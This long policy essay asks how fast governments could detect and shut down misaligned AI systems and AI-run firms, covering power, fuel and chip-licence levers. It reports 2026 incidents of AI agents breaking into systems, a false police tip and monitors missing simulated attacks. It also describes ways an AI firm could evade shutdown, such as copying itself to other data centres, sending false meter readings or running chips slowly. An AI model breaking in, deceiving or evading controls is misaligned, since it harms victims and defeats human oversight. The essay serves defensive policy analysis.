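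That search missed a break-in from January. Anthropic's staff found it in August, when they came across more tests with internet access while collecting transcripts for METR. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the much wider search that followed. A first scan of about 481 million transcripts picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review, and the review found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. Anthropic was therefore using Claude to look for misconduct by Claude, and although people could check the cases it flagged, they could not have read the millions it passed over.

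Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company's monitoring had neglected tests, especially those run by outside partners. The company had generally reviewed only a sample of the transcripts, after the tests had run. The paper also says that human reviewers sometimes dismissed automated monitors' flags on faulty training environments as false alarms, so models trained in those environments for longer than they should have.

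The least harmful incident also took a long time to surface. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was practising tasks on randomly selected web pages when it filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website, saying it might know something about an unsolved murder. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police did not know about this until Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later. They then found the tip in the website's records, marked as spam. The spam filter had kept the tip out of the murder investigation, but it had also hidden the only sign the police had that an AI system was sending them false information. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip*, cites a TechCrunch report that Anthropic itself took more than two months to discover what had happened.

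The news came out on 9 October, the day Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). The report covered other unwanted actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. Anthropic judged the practical effects minimal and had briefed the White House and each agency involved.

| Incident | Event | Developer finds out | Developer tells the victims | Public disclosure |
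|---|---|---|---|---|
| Break-in at Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 20 July | 21 July |
| Three break-ins by Claude models | April onwards | 24 July | From 27 July | 30 July |
| Fourth break-in by a Claude model | January | August | By 9 September | 9 September |
| False tip to Philadelphia police | 18 July | After mid-September | 7 October | 9 October |

The companies took between about a week and seven months to find out, and then between a day and several weeks to tell the public. Hugging Face's announcement helped OpenAI identify its own agents, OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to check its logs, and Anthropic's work with METR exposed the January break-in. Some of these delays would probably have been longer if Hugging Face had kept quiet.

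Companies can detect misalignment sooner by monitoring more of what their AI systems do, but only if the monitors catch the behavior that matters. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* reports that Anthropic tested its monitoring on 40 simulated attacks, with ten trials. Twenty of the attacks were never caught, and only eight were caught every time. The UK AI Security Institute concluded in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that frontier models are getting harder to oversee.

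### What reporting deadlines can shorten

California and the EU both set deadlines for reporting serious AI incidents. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, applies to developers of the most powerful models. The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets deadlines for providers of high-risk systems, such as those that help run power grids or select job applicants. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for these systems. Makers of the most capable general-purpose models can also sign the EU's code of practice, which sets its own deadlines.

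| Rule | What the company must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California's act | A critical safety incident | 15 days after discovering it |
| California's act | A critical safety incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours after discovering the risk |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a widespread infringement | 2 days after becoming aware of it |
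| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | A death | 10 days |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Other serious incidents | 15 days |
| EU code of practice | Disruption of critical infrastructure / serious cybersecurity breach / death / other serious harm | 2 / 5 / 10 / 15 days after learning of the model's involvement |

All of these deadlines start when the company knows about an incident. They shorten the time between the developer believing there is a problem and the government believing it, but they don't directly reduce the time a company takes to notice an incident or to believe what it has noticed. If Anthropic discovered the false tip in mid-September at the earliest, a 15-day rule would have saved the police a few days out of 81, even if it had covered such a minor matter.

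California's rule probably wouldn't have covered most of the incidents of 2026. It defines a critical safety incident mainly by death, injury or catastrophic harm. It also covers cases where a model deceives its developer to get round controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Lawyers could argue about whether the agents at OpenAI fit that description. The EU's code fits the incidents better because it lists serious cybersecurity breaches.

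Other provisions of the California act could help earlier. The act lets members of the public report incidents to the state's emergency office, and it protects safety staff who warn the authorities about a catastrophic risk. An engineer who sees something alarming could therefore warn the government before their managers are convinced.

### Deciding without knowing who did it

Once officials believe that something is wrong, they still have to agree on what to do. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes exercises on this by RAND, an American research organisation, which ran the same scenario four times over two months from spring 2025. Each run lasted two hours. About 50 people played members of the US National Security Council's Principals Committee, which advises the president in a crisis, while a facilitator played the national security adviser. Seven of the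 participants were current or former heads or deputy heads of the kind who sit on the committee, ten were current or former government staff, and the rest were analysts.

In the opening turn, a cyberattack has hit vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States. Twenty-six people are dead in Los Angeles, other countries report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is responsible. By the next turn, a week later, the government has confirmed that the attackers were AI agents outside anyone's control. The agents have spread through computer systems around the world and begun to take over factories, and they do not communicate with people or reveal their goals.

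The participants wanted different responses depending on whom they suspected. If China was behind the attack, they considered it an act of war and wanted to move quickly to prevent Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks before the agents spread further. A government can't easily mobilise against China while seeking its close cooperation, so the participants felt they had to identify the attacker before choosing a response.

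Participants did find some measures that made sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that the attackers might have reached. But they doubted that the government could carry out a large shutdown. They didn't know which systems were most at risk or how to switch off only those, and they wanted to know what wider economic damage a shutdown would cause. In two of the runs, they discussed what to ask of the public. Some thought civilians might have to destroy dangerous machines themselves, while others feared that this would wreck equipment the country would need for its recovery.

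The week between turns is part of Smith and colleagues' script and wasn't meant to measure how long a decision would take. As a rough comparison, OpenAI took about a week after the break-in at Hugging Face to identify its own agents, with access to their logs and help from the victim. Investigators who had to get the same information from a hostile government could well need longer.

Attribution would be difficult for a different reason in an automated economy. Critch's production web has no attacker, because competition keeps every firm on the same course. Officials might know exactly which companies own which factories and still disagree about the cause. Some would blame particular firms and want to prosecute them, some would want to change the rules for the whole market, and others would want an agreement with rival countries before doing anything. These remedies are easier to combine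 than war and cooperation, but a government that tries the wrong one first could lose a year.

### A century of warnings about asbestos

History suggests that governments can wait a long time to act even when they know the cause of a harm and its victims. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001) traces the asbestos case back to 1898, when Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, reported that the dust was harming workers. In 1906 a French factory inspector reported about 50 deaths among asbestos textile workers. British officials investigated in 1911 and 1917 and found too little evidence to justify action.

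In 1930, a government study found lung disease in two thirds of the long-serving workers at an asbestos factory in Rochdale. Britain introduced dust controls the next year but enforced them poorly. In 1955, the epidemiologist Richard Doll established that workers at the same factory had a high risk of lung cancer. Within a decade, other researchers had linked asbestos to mesothelioma, another deadly cancer, in workers' relatives and people who lived nearby. In 1999, the EU agreed to ban the remaining uses of asbestos.

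Thirty-two years passed between the first warning and a study that the British government accepted, and another 69 passed before the EU's ban. Even counting from Doll's result, the ban took 44 years. By this measure, people spent more time deciding than detecting, though the two overlapped because the evidence on cancer came later than the evidence on other lung disease. The agency cites a Dutch estimate that a ban in 1965 instead of 1993 would have spared the Netherlands some 34,000 victims.

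Asbestos is an extreme case, and the agency chose its cases to illustrate late action. Governments can move much faster. Scientists reported the hole in the ozone layer in 1985, and countries agreed in 1987 to limit the chemicals responsible, although other researchers had warned about them in 1974. A ban on asbestos still worked after a hundred years because asbestos couldn't act to prevent one, although its manufacturers could lobby. AI-run firms building their own power plants might not leave governments that much time.

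### When there is no incident to report

Each of the incidents of 2026 has a date, and most have a victim who could confirm that something had happened. Investigators could find the first message on the board in the logs and count the days. If a whole economy drifted away from human interests, there might be no such date or victim. Management software could gradually favour trade with other automated firms over serving people while every contract was legal and every customer satisfied. No company would then have an incident to report, so none of the legal deadlines would start to run.

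People also wouldn't know when to start counting, because the firms' course could become misaligned without anyone noticing. Historians might one day choose a date, as the European Environment Agency did for asbestos, but they would be using knowledge that nobody had at the time.

The table also covers only incidents that somebody found. Any that remain undiscovered already have longer lags than their counterparts in the table, so averaging the known cases would make detection look faster than it is. The AI companies were also unusually well placed to find incidents, because they owned the systems, had kept the transcripts, and in most cases could read the models' own plain-English descriptions of what they were doing. An economy's records are spread across millions of firms, many of which would have commercial reasons to keep them private.

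Misalignment might be easier to notice in an economy than in a data centre test, because a drifting economy would affect far more people and some of them would complain. Statistical agencies, journalists, unions and competitors all watch how companies behave, and a large effect is easier to detect than one false tip among thousands. The speed of the response would depend largely on whether the harm showed up in something that people measure independently of the firms. If household incomes or food supplies fell, people might raise the alarm quickly. In Christiano's story, incomes and food supplies don't fall, because the machines have learned to keep all such measures high.

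Governments could make up for the lack of a clear date to act by setting a trigger in advance. They could decide, for instance, to investigate if the share of automated firms' sales that goes to human customers falls below a certain level. Officials could then investigate without first proving misalignment. They would still need figures that the firms could not falsify and a threshold that leaves enough time to respond.

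## Cutting the power

Electricity is probably the fastest lever officials have once they decide to act. A large data centre or automated factory draws its power from a high-voltage line, and the utility that owns the line can disconnect the site in a fraction of a second by opening a circuit breaker. The site's own staff can do the same. How long a shutdown takes therefore depends mostly on who may order it, how much notice they must give and what the site does when the power goes off.

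American regulators wrote their rules on cutting power to large customers to prevent blackouts. Using the rules to stop a dangerous company would be new, but they show how quickly power can be cut.

### Who can order a disconnection

The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 6*, a 2025 law, requires utilities to be able to cut off new customers on the high-voltage network when the grid is so short of electricity that some customers have to lose power. Utilities must install the equipment for this before they connect the customer. The rule covers sites that connect after 31 December 2025 and exempts critical industrial customers and critical gas facilities.

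Another provision normally applies to new sites of 75 megawatts or more. If such a site has backup generators that can cover at least half its demand, ERCOT, which operates most of the Texas grid, can direct the utility to make the site either run on those generators or cut its consumption. ERCOT must first use up nearly all the other reserves it can buy.

The law had an early test in July 2026, when the state's utility commission ruled on a plan for a 260-megawatt AI data centre beside an existing wind farm, developed in partnership with Google (White & Case, *PUCT affirms curtailment authority over co-located data centers*, 2026). The data centre must be able to stop drawing power completely within 30 minutes of an emergency instruction, without compensation. Utility Dive reports that this includes physically opening a breaker if necessary, and that ERCOT should give an hour's notice when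 it can.

The companies objected that another data centre on the site was already required to shut down in an emergency, which would free as much power as the wind farm could produce. They also warned that a 30-minute shutdown could damage servers and destroy data. The commission rejected both arguments and treated the damage as a commercial risk that the companies had accepted in return for a faster connection. For this site, at least, regulators did not consider the risk of damage a good enough reason to rule out a shutdown in a grid emergency.

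*FERC Directs Grid Operators to Reform Procedures for Large Loads* (Wilson and Li, 2026) explains six orders that the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) issued to regional grid operators in June 2026. These operators and their members serve nearly two thirds of US electricity demand. The orders require them to justify or rewrite their rules for new customers of 50 megawatts or more. FERC wants them to offer contracts to customers who agree to use less power when the grid is short, and to make it easier for customers to bring their own new generators. The contracts would make more sites easy to cut off, though some sites with their own generators could be harder to shut down.

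The federal government can also act within hours. In January 2026, as a winter storm approached, ERCOT asked for permission to direct data centres and other large sites to run their backup generators. The US Department of Energy's *Order No. 202-26-01* granted it the same day. In June, PJM, which runs the grid for all or part of 13 states and Washington, D.C., asked for similar powers before a heatwave. PJM's *Request for Emergency Order Under Federal Power Act, Section 202(c)* (2026) proposed letting utilities disconnect large sites to help move them onto their generators, under a new procedure that allows 15 minutes for the switch.

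The department agreed, and extended the order on 3 July. According to the US Department of Energy's *Order No. 202-26-33A Regarding Backup Generation Resources* (2026), PJM had come close to using these powers the evening before. The department's *Energy Secretary Secures Mid-Atlantic Grid Ahead of Anticipated Stressed System Conditions* (2026) records that PJM applied for another order on a Sunday in October and had it by Monday. Certrec's *Energy Secretary Issues Emergency Order to Deploy Backup Generation in the Mid-Atlantic* (2026) reproduces a government announcement that backup generation ran in Florida during a cold spell in February, but doesn't specify whether any of that generation was at data centres.

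In the invented example, officials needed nine months to issue an order and six months to carry it out. In these cases they needed about a day to issue it and minutes to carry it out, because they had agreed in advance on the danger, the authority and the procedure. No such agreement exists for a misaligned company. The law behind the federal orders lets the energy secretary require the generation and delivery of electricity during a shortage or a surge in demand. The secretary's orders also cite "other causes", which a lawyer might try to interpret broadly, but the power to make a plant deliver electricity does not obviously include the power to withhold it from a customer.

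### What backup generators do to the result

A data centre can keep running after it loses its grid connection. Webb (2026), in *Texas approves grid standards to keep data centers online*, reports that data centres can leave the grid within milliseconds of detecting a disturbance and switch to backup generators. The emergency orders rely on this to save electricity for other customers while the computers keep running. The US Department of Energy estimates that more than 35 gigawatts of backup generation stand unused across the country. A gigawatt can power roughly 750,000 American homes.

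Anyone who wanted to stop the computing would therefore have to block fuel deliveries as well. Data centres commonly store enough diesel for one to three days. A site using 100 megawatts would burn roughly 650,000 litres a day, or nearly 20 road tankers' worth, and police could easily turn back that many. Backup generators extend the time a shutdown takes from minutes to days, but the site still depends on outside fuel. A few days would be long enough, however, for an AI-run firm to copy its software to data centres elsewhere, so officials who cut off one site at a time might never shut down every copy.

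A power cut would probably stop an automated factory sooner than the software that manages it. Most factories have much less backup power than data centres, and robots, unlike software, can't be moved to another building over the internet.

### How much power data centres make for themselves

A growing number of data centres are building power plants for everyday use rather than just for emergencies, mostly because they would otherwise wait years for a grid connection. Engineers call such a plant "behind the meter" because it sits on the customer's side of the utility's meter. Cleanview (2026), a market research firm, counted about two gigawatts of behind-the-meter capacity operating at four projects in mid-2026. Three quarters of that capacity belonged to xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which had added dozens of mobile gas turbines near Memphis.

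Plans are far larger, although the counts overlap and use different definitions. Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Plan to Boost On-Site Gas Power 57-Fold, BNEF Says* (2026) covers projects worldwide, almost 90 per cent of them in the United States. Gulf News' *AI data centers drive off-grid gas boom, rivaling Mexico’s power capacity* gives Cleanview's figure for planned capacity. Argus Media reports a count by the Environmental Integrity Project, a campaign group. Global Energy Monitor (2026), a research organisation, counts gas plants whose main purpose is to supply data centres, whether or not the plants are behind the meter.

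| Who counted | Reported by | Planned capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Cleanview | Gulf News | 97 GW at about 60 data centres |
| BloombergNEF | Bloomberg Government | about 114 GW in 115 projects |
| Environmental Integrity Project | Argus Media | about 143 GW at 74 gas plants |
| Global Energy Monitor | Axios | 189 GW of US gas plants |

Companies will not build all of this. Global Energy Monitor found that nearly a quarter of the projects had no start year. Human Progress quotes an estimate by Cleanview's founder that about 30 per cent of proposed American gas plants have historically started operating. At that rate, about 57 of the 189 gigawatts would start operating, which is still more than 25 times what was running in mid-2026.

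Cleanview expected between 2.8 and 3.2 gigawatts to be running by the end of 2026, which means capacity was doubling every nine to twelve months. If every project with a signed tenant kept to its timetable, the total would reach 13 gigawatts by the end of 2027, doubling in slightly under six months. Cleanview sees good reason to doubt this. These rates happen to be close to the two in the invented example. But data centres are also using more grid electricity, so the share of their power that comes from their own plants will grow more slowly than those plants' capacity.

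These totals also don't show how many sites could run without the grid, because a site with a plant behind the meter may also have a grid connection. The Texas wind project would share its grid connection with the data centres, while the wider site has another 933 megawatts of gas turbines under construction with no grid connection. Someone working on such projects told S&P Global that on-site power is mostly a temporary measure until sites can connect to the grid. If so, many of these sites will become easier to cut off once they are connected, provided they retire their own plants instead of keeping them as a reserve.

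White & Case suggests that requiring data centres to shut down within 30 minutes could encourage them to build long-lasting storage or systems with no connection to the grid.

### Fuel, parts and permits

A data centre that no longer needs the grid still depends on people. Most of the power plants planned for such sites burn gas delivered by pipeline, which someone outside the site can shut off by closing a valve. How long a site could keep running depends on its power source. The times below are rough engineering figures for a site that loses all deliveries but keeps its staff.

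| Source of power | What it needs from outside | How long it could keep running |
|---|---|---|
| Gas turbines | A steady flow from a pipeline | Minutes to hours, unless they can burn stored fuel |
| Diesel generators | Deliveries by tanker | Usually one to three days |
| Nuclear reactor | New fuel every 18 to 24 months | Up to about two years |
| Solar panels and batteries | Replacement parts | Years, with output falling as parts fail |

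An on-site gas plant moves the energy lever from the electricity company to the gas company without making it much slower. A reactor or a solar farm would slow it by years. The number of gigawatts is therefore a poor guide to how much time people have left, because a gigawatt of gas turbines would fail on a completely different schedule from a gigawatt of solar panels with batteries.

States can also use this lever before anyone builds the plant. New Mexico blocked a pipeline that would have fuelled a 2.45-gigawatt plant for one of OpenAI and Oracle's data centres, according to Cleanview. Officials find it much easier to refuse a pipeline than to close one that a running business depends on. But Fortune (2026) reports that companies can build plants behind the meter without approval from utilities or regional grid operators, which would normally examine a large new customer.

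Even after construction, many generators can run only as much as their air-quality permits allow, although governments can waive these limits. ERCOT (2026) notes that the January order allowed backup generators to exceed the limits in their federal environmental permits. This part of the energy lever therefore depends, in practice, on the legal lever.

Gas turbines also need regular inspections and replacement blades, and few companies make large turbines. Semafor's *Data center demand drives gas development surge* (2026) reports that some suppliers are warning of waits of several years for new ones. As long as people run the turbine makers, they could refuse to service a plant, but it might run for a year or more before the lack of service stopped it.

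Officials lose the fuel lever when the firms control the fuel as well as the plant. Pipeline companies are already combining the two. S&P Global reports that Williams has built a pipeline in Ohio to supply gas plants it is developing for data centres, with extra capacity to supply others. Williams is a conventional company with human managers and regulators, and it could close the valve. If an automated firm bought a company like it, along with some gas wells, officials would have to send people to close the valves by hand.

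### Power stations without staff

At present, people in a power plant's control room can carry out an order to shut it down. They can also shut it down without an order, or refuse to keep it running. Operators already control some small plants remotely, and may later control larger ones the same way.

Automation replaces these people. If AI systems ran both the data centre and its power plant, officials would have to trust one AI system to carry out an order against another, or enter the site. A signal to reduce power use might be no more reliable than the software that was meant to keep OpenAI's agents offline, because the data centre's software could ignore the signal or send back a false meter reading. A utility can open a breaker outside the fence without the site's cooperation, provided that the utility's control system is separate and its staff know how to open the breaker by hand.

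A power plant can run without operators long before it can run without people. Someone still has to replace worn blades and failed transformers, and it is much less certain that machines could do all of that work and also make the parts. But maintenance workers would have far less control than operators. If a crew that visits every few months refuses to come, the plant may keep running until its next serious fault.

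### Hospitals and water on the same grid

Opening one large customer's breaker need not affect a nearby hospital, but cutting power to the whole region would. The January order refers to the Texas winter storm of 2021, in which millions of people lost heat, light and water for days and more than 200 died. Officials who could not isolate the data centres would risk causing harm of that kind if they cut power to the region.

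Even precise cuts can be dangerous if they are too sudden. Power stations must match demand from moment to moment, and when a lot of demand disappears at once, the grid's frequency and voltage can shift enough to make other equipment disconnect. *PJM eyes data center, crypto reliability requirements* (Howland, 2026) reports that data centres drawing a combined 3.8 gigawatts dropped off the grid in Virginia on 22 July 2026, the largest such event in PJM's history. *3 GW Off PJM, Again* (Savalia, 2026) describes a loss of several gigawatts within seconds. An executive at a company that sells backup power to data centres told Webb that losing 2.6 gigawatts at once in West Texas could black out the whole region.

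So a government that wanted to stop every data centre in Texas would have to disconnect them in stages while power stations reduced their output, rather than all at once. This would take longer, but probably still only hours. Texas now requires large data centres to stay connected through brief disturbances, and can disconnect those that don't. This makes accidental mass disconnections less likely but has little effect on planned ones.

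Gas networks have a similar problem. A main pipeline may supply homes and public power stations as well as a data centre, so officials need a valve on the branch that serves only the data centre. They also need to keep power flowing to the pipeline's own equipment.

The hardest case is a service that is wired separately from a data centre but depends on software running there. The federal orders exempt backup generators that serve hospitals, emergency call centres, water treatment works and "other similar facilities". If software in a data centre controls a water company's pumps, disconnecting the data centre may stop the water even though the waterworks still has power. The water company would need people or simpler machines that could run the pumps without the software, since better switches would not keep the water running.

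### Data centres in orbit

A data centre in space would run on solar panels, so it would need no cable, pipeline or fuel tanker. In January 2026, SpaceX asked the US Federal Communications Commission for permission to launch up to a million data-centre satellites, at altitudes of 500 to 2,000 kilometres. SpaceX bought xAI a few days later, so the company with the largest application for computing in orbit also owns most of the on-site gas power that Cleanview counted.

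Early tests have been tiny in comparison. In May 2025, the Chinese company ADA Space launched the first 12 satellites of a planned 2,800-satellite computing network. In November, the American start-up Starcloud launched a satellite carrying a single Nvidia H100, a chip common in data centres, and later used it to train and run small language models. A 260-megawatt data centre on the ground could hold more than 100,000 such chips. Google has announced plans to launch two prototype satellites by early 2027.

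People on the ground would keep several other levers. They build the rockets, satellites and chips, and they run the ground stations. Satellites in low orbits typically last about five years, so if a government stopped the launches, the network would shrink as satellites failed. If that were the only method, execution would take about five years, far too long for anyone waiting for proof of misalignment before acting.

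Cutting the radio and laser links to the ground would work much faster. The chips would keep computing, but they could no longer manage factories or companies on Earth. A country might not be able to do this alone if the satellites could send data to ground stations elsewhere. Shooting the satellites down would be a poor substitute, because no country could hit a million of them and the debris would threaten everyone's satellites. Air resistance pulls down a dead satellite at 500 kilometres within years, but one at 2,000 kilometres stays up for many centuries.

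### Signs that the energy lever is close to expiring

The most direct sign would be a rise in the share of computing that could run for a month without electricity or fuel from outside. A month is an arbitrary threshold, but it would exclude ordinary diesel backup and nearly all gas plants that depend on someone else's pipeline. Announcements of new plants are a poor guide because most of those plants may never be built.

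Governments may find this share hard to measure. Texas requires large customers to tell their utility about their backup generators, and in August 2026 the governor ordered an audit of how proposed data centres waiting for a grid connection would get their power. Both measures apply to companies that want a connection, so a company that builds its own plant and never asks for one could escape both. The official figures would then be least complete for the sites that are hardest to cut off.

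Changes of ownership and staffing would be easier to see. Officials should worry if automated firms start buying pipelines, gas wells or companies that service turbines, particularly if the same firms run power plants with nobody on site. Any one of these purchases could look like ordinary business, but a firm that made all of them would have removed most of the outsiders who could refuse to supply it.

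Officials could lose the legal authority they can most easily use to cut off data centres while the breakers still work. Texas already exempts critical industrial customers from its rule on cutting off new sites, and the federal orders leave out equipment that serves critical needs. Officials would lose that authority if legislators extended such exemptions to data centres because hospitals, banks or water companies depend on them. Companies would have a good argument for the exemption, and it would get stronger as more services came to depend on their data centres.

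Regular drills would give the clearest evidence of whether cutting the power still works. A utility could disconnect a large site, keep fuel deliveries away and record how long the computers kept running, which services failed and whether the firm moved its work elsewhere. If the computers ran longer in each drill, cutting the power would be becoming less effective. If officials started cancelling drills because a few hours without the data centre would do too much harm, they might already have lost cutting the power as a practical option.

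## Withholding or switching off the chips

A government can act against AI-run firms through their chips in three ways. It can stop the supply of new chips, order known data centres to shut down or, if chips are built to need a licence to run, refuse to renew it. Stopping the supply could take years to disable a firm. A shutdown order can work within hours, but it misses any data centre that officials don't know about or can't reach. Refusing to renew licences could stop chips within days wherever they were, but today's AI chips don't have the lock needed to enforce a licence. People could therefore lose these levers at different times.

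### Stopping the supply

Very few companies can make advanced chips. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made over 90 per cent of the world's advanced semiconductors as of 2023. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, adds that the memory and the lithography machines also come from a handful of suppliers. A few governments acting together could stop most of the world's new supply.

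A ban on selling chips to particular buyers is hard to enforce. The United States has restricted exports of its most advanced AI chips to China since 2022, yet *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips there in 2024 and 2025. A chip may pass through a server maker, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user, and any of them can divert it. AI-run firms under a similar ban could buy through front companies. A ban on making the chips would be much harder to evade, but it would also affect every hospital and university that wanted new ones.

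Even a perfect ban would leave every installed chip running. Researchers measure the world's stock in H100-equivalents, which count each chip by its peak speed relative to Nvidia's H100. *Largest AI Data Center* estimates the stock at 20.2 million H100-equivalents on 31 March 2026. Emberson reports in *Global AI computing capacity doubles every 7 months, Epoch research finds* that capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. If growth has continued at that pace, the stock in early December 2026 is about 45 million. These estimates are pieced together from company accounts and press reports. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* rates its figures for Nvidia as the most certain and those for Amazon as the least.

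Chips already sold also take time to install. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* estimates that companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025 and that about 16 million were running, assuming a three-month delay between sale and use. If all sales had stopped then, the computing power in use would still have grown by about a quarter over the next three months.

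How long the firms could then last depends on how many chips they have, how many they need and how long the chips work. Suppose that they need 5 million H100-equivalents to keep operating, a number invented for this example, and that their chips wear out at a steady rate. Then:

time until the firms run short = chip lifetime × (1 − need ÷ stock)

| Firms' stock when supply stops | Chips last three years | Chips last five years |
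|---|---|---|
| 6 million | 6 months | 10 months |
| 10 million | 18 months | 30 months |
| 20 million | 27 months | 45 months |

Without replacements, a firm with barely enough chips runs short within a year, while a firm with four times as many as it needs runs short only after more than three-quarters of them have failed. This takes longer if the chips are more durable.

The real delay would probably be longer, because most chips in a fast-growing stock are new. After a year of 3.3-fold growth, about 70 per cent of the computing power is less than a year old. If every chip lasted five years, nine tenths of that computing power would remain three years after the ban, and the firms with 20 million would run short after 57 months instead of 45.

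Such a long execution time makes the point of no return come earlier. Suppose the firms could make their own chips from month 60, a decision takes nine months, as in the earlier example, and the ban needs 45 months to work. Officials would have to start deciding by month 6, even though human-run companies would still control the whole chip supply for another four and a half years.

A ban limits growth much sooner. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates that OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025. Six months after its last chip delivery, a firm that had planned to grow at that rate would have half the computing power it had planned for. That could give governments time to use a faster lever.

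### Shutting down known data centres

A data centre's operators can stop its chips without cutting the power, by ending a program, closing a customer's account or disconnecting the building from the internet. According to Epoch AI, as of 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their computing power from companies such as Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave. A few providers could therefore stop most of what either company runs.

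AI companies are preparing faster ways to stop their own systems. Axios reports that when OpenAI's monitor raises an alarm about an agent, staff must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Salesforce's MuleSoft sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that blocks the credentials an agent needs to do its work. Both methods work only if a company wants to stop its own software. An AI-run firm may have nobody who wants to, and officials would then need the cooperation of the company that rents it computing power.

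Closing the best-known AI companies' accounts would leave most chips running. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had fewer than 4 million of the 16 million H100-equivalents running at the end of 2025. The large sites tracked in *Largest AI Data Center* held about 26 per cent of the world's capacity in March 2026. Governments can find more of that capacity than outside researchers because they can demand sales records. Barnett also points out that most AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres, which makes it easier to locate.

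The remaining chips matter because a model needs far fewer of them to run than to train. Barnett estimates that training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, while a cluster of a few can run a copy. The largest openly available models take up about a terabyte, which a firm could send to another building in less than 15 minutes over a connection of ten gigabits a second. Officials would therefore have to close the sites at almost the same time.

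Shutting down known data centres is a much better way to halt an automated business than to eliminate the software that runs it. One copy of the model might survive on a few chips, but it could not do the work of a large company. If the company needed thousands of copies to manage its factories, closing the big sites would stop most of that work.

To cut off a firm that rents chips, a cloud company has to know which accounts the firm is using. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes rules that would make cloud companies verify who their customers are, but a customer refused by one company could split its work among several others. If officials couldn't tell which accounts were the firm's, they might have to close whole data centres that banks and hospitals also use.

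### Chips that run only with a licence

*Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, proposes a way to stop chips that officials can't reach. Every high-performance data-centre chip would carry a secure module that checks whether the chip has up-to-date software and a valid operating licence. The manufacturer or a regulator would renew the licence periodically. If the licence ran out, the module would stop the chip from working.

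Parts of the design already exist. iPhones use on-chip security to block unauthorised apps, and Google remotely checks that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres. But manufacturers don't usually design commercial versions of these protections to withstand a well-funded attacker with physical access to the chip. CNAS suggested starting with software updates on exported chips, then moving to chips that reveal tampering, and eventually to chips that resist it. The system would also need a record of who owns each chip, and some inspections.

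*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) describes chips that stop unless they keep receiving permission to run. Officials can stop these chips by withholding permission, without having to find them. The paper explains that nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip that is in an unknown place, offline and behind shielding.

In Petrie's design, thousands of small security circuits are placed among the parts of the chip that do the calculations. Each circuit produces a random number and sends it to the licensing authority, which returns a digital signature valid only for that number. If the signature is valid, the circuit adds to an allowance, which shrinks with every operation and starts from zero whenever the chip is switched on. When the allowance runs out, the circuit blocks a small but essential part of the chip. A thief would have to defeat most of the circuits without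 damaging the logic beside them. Petrie calculates that 10,000 circuits would take up less than 1 per cent of an H100.

He suggests licences that last for days, so that a broken network connection doesn't stop legitimate work, but this means the execution time is also a few days. Shorter licences would stop a misbehaving firm sooner but would also shut down more innocent users whenever the licensing service failed. The allowance counts operations, not hours, so a firm that expected to lose its licence could stretch its remaining allowance by running its chips slowly.

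The keys used to sign the licences become a target, because anyone who stole them could license any number of chips, and anyone who destroyed every copy could disable the chips permanently. Petrie recommends keeping backups in several places and requiring several independent parties to agree before the keys are used. Those parties would also have to remain independent of the firms. If an automated company ran the licensing service and renewed every licence by default, the mechanism would still work, but nobody would be using it to control the chips.

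### How far these mechanisms had come by late 2026

CNAS estimated that leading companies would need between 18 months and four years to develop adequate hardware security. Ansari cites a further four years for enough of the new chips to come into use. If chipmakers had started work when CNAS published its proposal in January 2024, the lever would have become widely usable between mid-2029 and early 2032. Each year of delay makes both dates a year later.

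Ansari's April 2026 review of 20 hardware mechanisms puts built-in enforcement among the least mature. It cites no working prototypes of devices that count a chip's operations. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) likewise describes enforcement as mostly policy proposals. It argues that switching off a whole chip would also stop harmless work on the same system, and favours chips that normally run AI at full speed and slow it down only when necessary. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) mentions a similar option, in which an expired licence slows a chip instead of stopping it.

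Existing chips are the largest gap. According to *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026), current hardware lacks these mechanisms, and engineers can't add them later unless the chip already has suitable built-in software. If every new chip had a lock and the stock kept growing 3.3-fold a year, unlocked chips would fall to about 30 per cent of computing power after one year and 9 per cent after two. But that 9 per cent would still amount to tens of millions of H100-equivalents. Barnett warns that a small untracked share can defeat the controls if the absolute number of chips is large.

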